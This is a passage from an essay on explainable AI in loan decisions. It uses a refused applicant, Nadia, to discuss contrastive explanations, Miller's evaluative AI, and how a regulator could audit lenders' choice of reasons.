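The easiest safeguard is to filter for truth first. The system discards every cause it lacks good evidence for, then chooses among the rest by simplicity or by what the listener needs. Miller gives roughly this advice to designers who want the most likely causes. This filter would stop the assistant from blaming Nadia's missed payments, as long as the assistant had information about what went into her score. It would not remove the other two explanations, because both were true. A second filter for causal weight would remove the age of the car, leaving only the choice between her debts and her history.

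The system can state how it made that choice. "Compared with people we barely accepted, the biggest difference was your debts" is only a few words longer than "your debts were too high", and from it Nadia learns what the foil was. A lender that had to include such a phrase in every refusal would find it harder to switch comparisons from one applicant to the next. It could still adopt the comparison that suited it best overall, so it might be better for a regulator to set the comparison. I would choose applicants who barely passed, because most people who are refused want to know why they weren't accepted, not how they differ from the average.

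Letting users ask for the rest of the explanation helps, but it isn't enough. It keeps the first answer short, and an applicant can learn about her debts with one more question. But Nadia has no reason to ask if she believes that her history explains the refusal. The assistant could partly fix this by adding that two other factors counted against her and naming the larger one.

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Miller makes the more radical proposal that decision-support systems stop recommending an answer and defending it. Under his alternative, evaluative AI, the person considers the options and the system gives evidence for and against each one. A loan officer would see that Nadia pays on time but has high debts and a short history, and would make up her own mind. Having no verdict to defer to should reduce overreliance. In a 2024 experiment on judging house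 prices, Le, Miller and colleagues found that people given such evidence decided more accurately and relied less on the system than people given recommendations. However, they also rejected good advice slightly more often.

This makes it harder to steer people by leaving out one side entirely, but somebody still has to choose the evidence. A system could list three trivial points in Nadia's favour and one serious point against her, or the reverse. Evaluative AI is also better suited to decisions that nobody has made yet. Once the lender has refused her, Nadia needs to know what led to the refusal, which a balanced list of her strengths and weaknesses could obscure.

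None of these measures lets Nadia detect a selection that serves the lender, because she sees only one explanation. An outsider with access to the records, such as a regulator, could compare the reasons given in a thousand refusals with the points lost, to see whether the lender tended to leave out the factors that applicants most often succeed in disputing.
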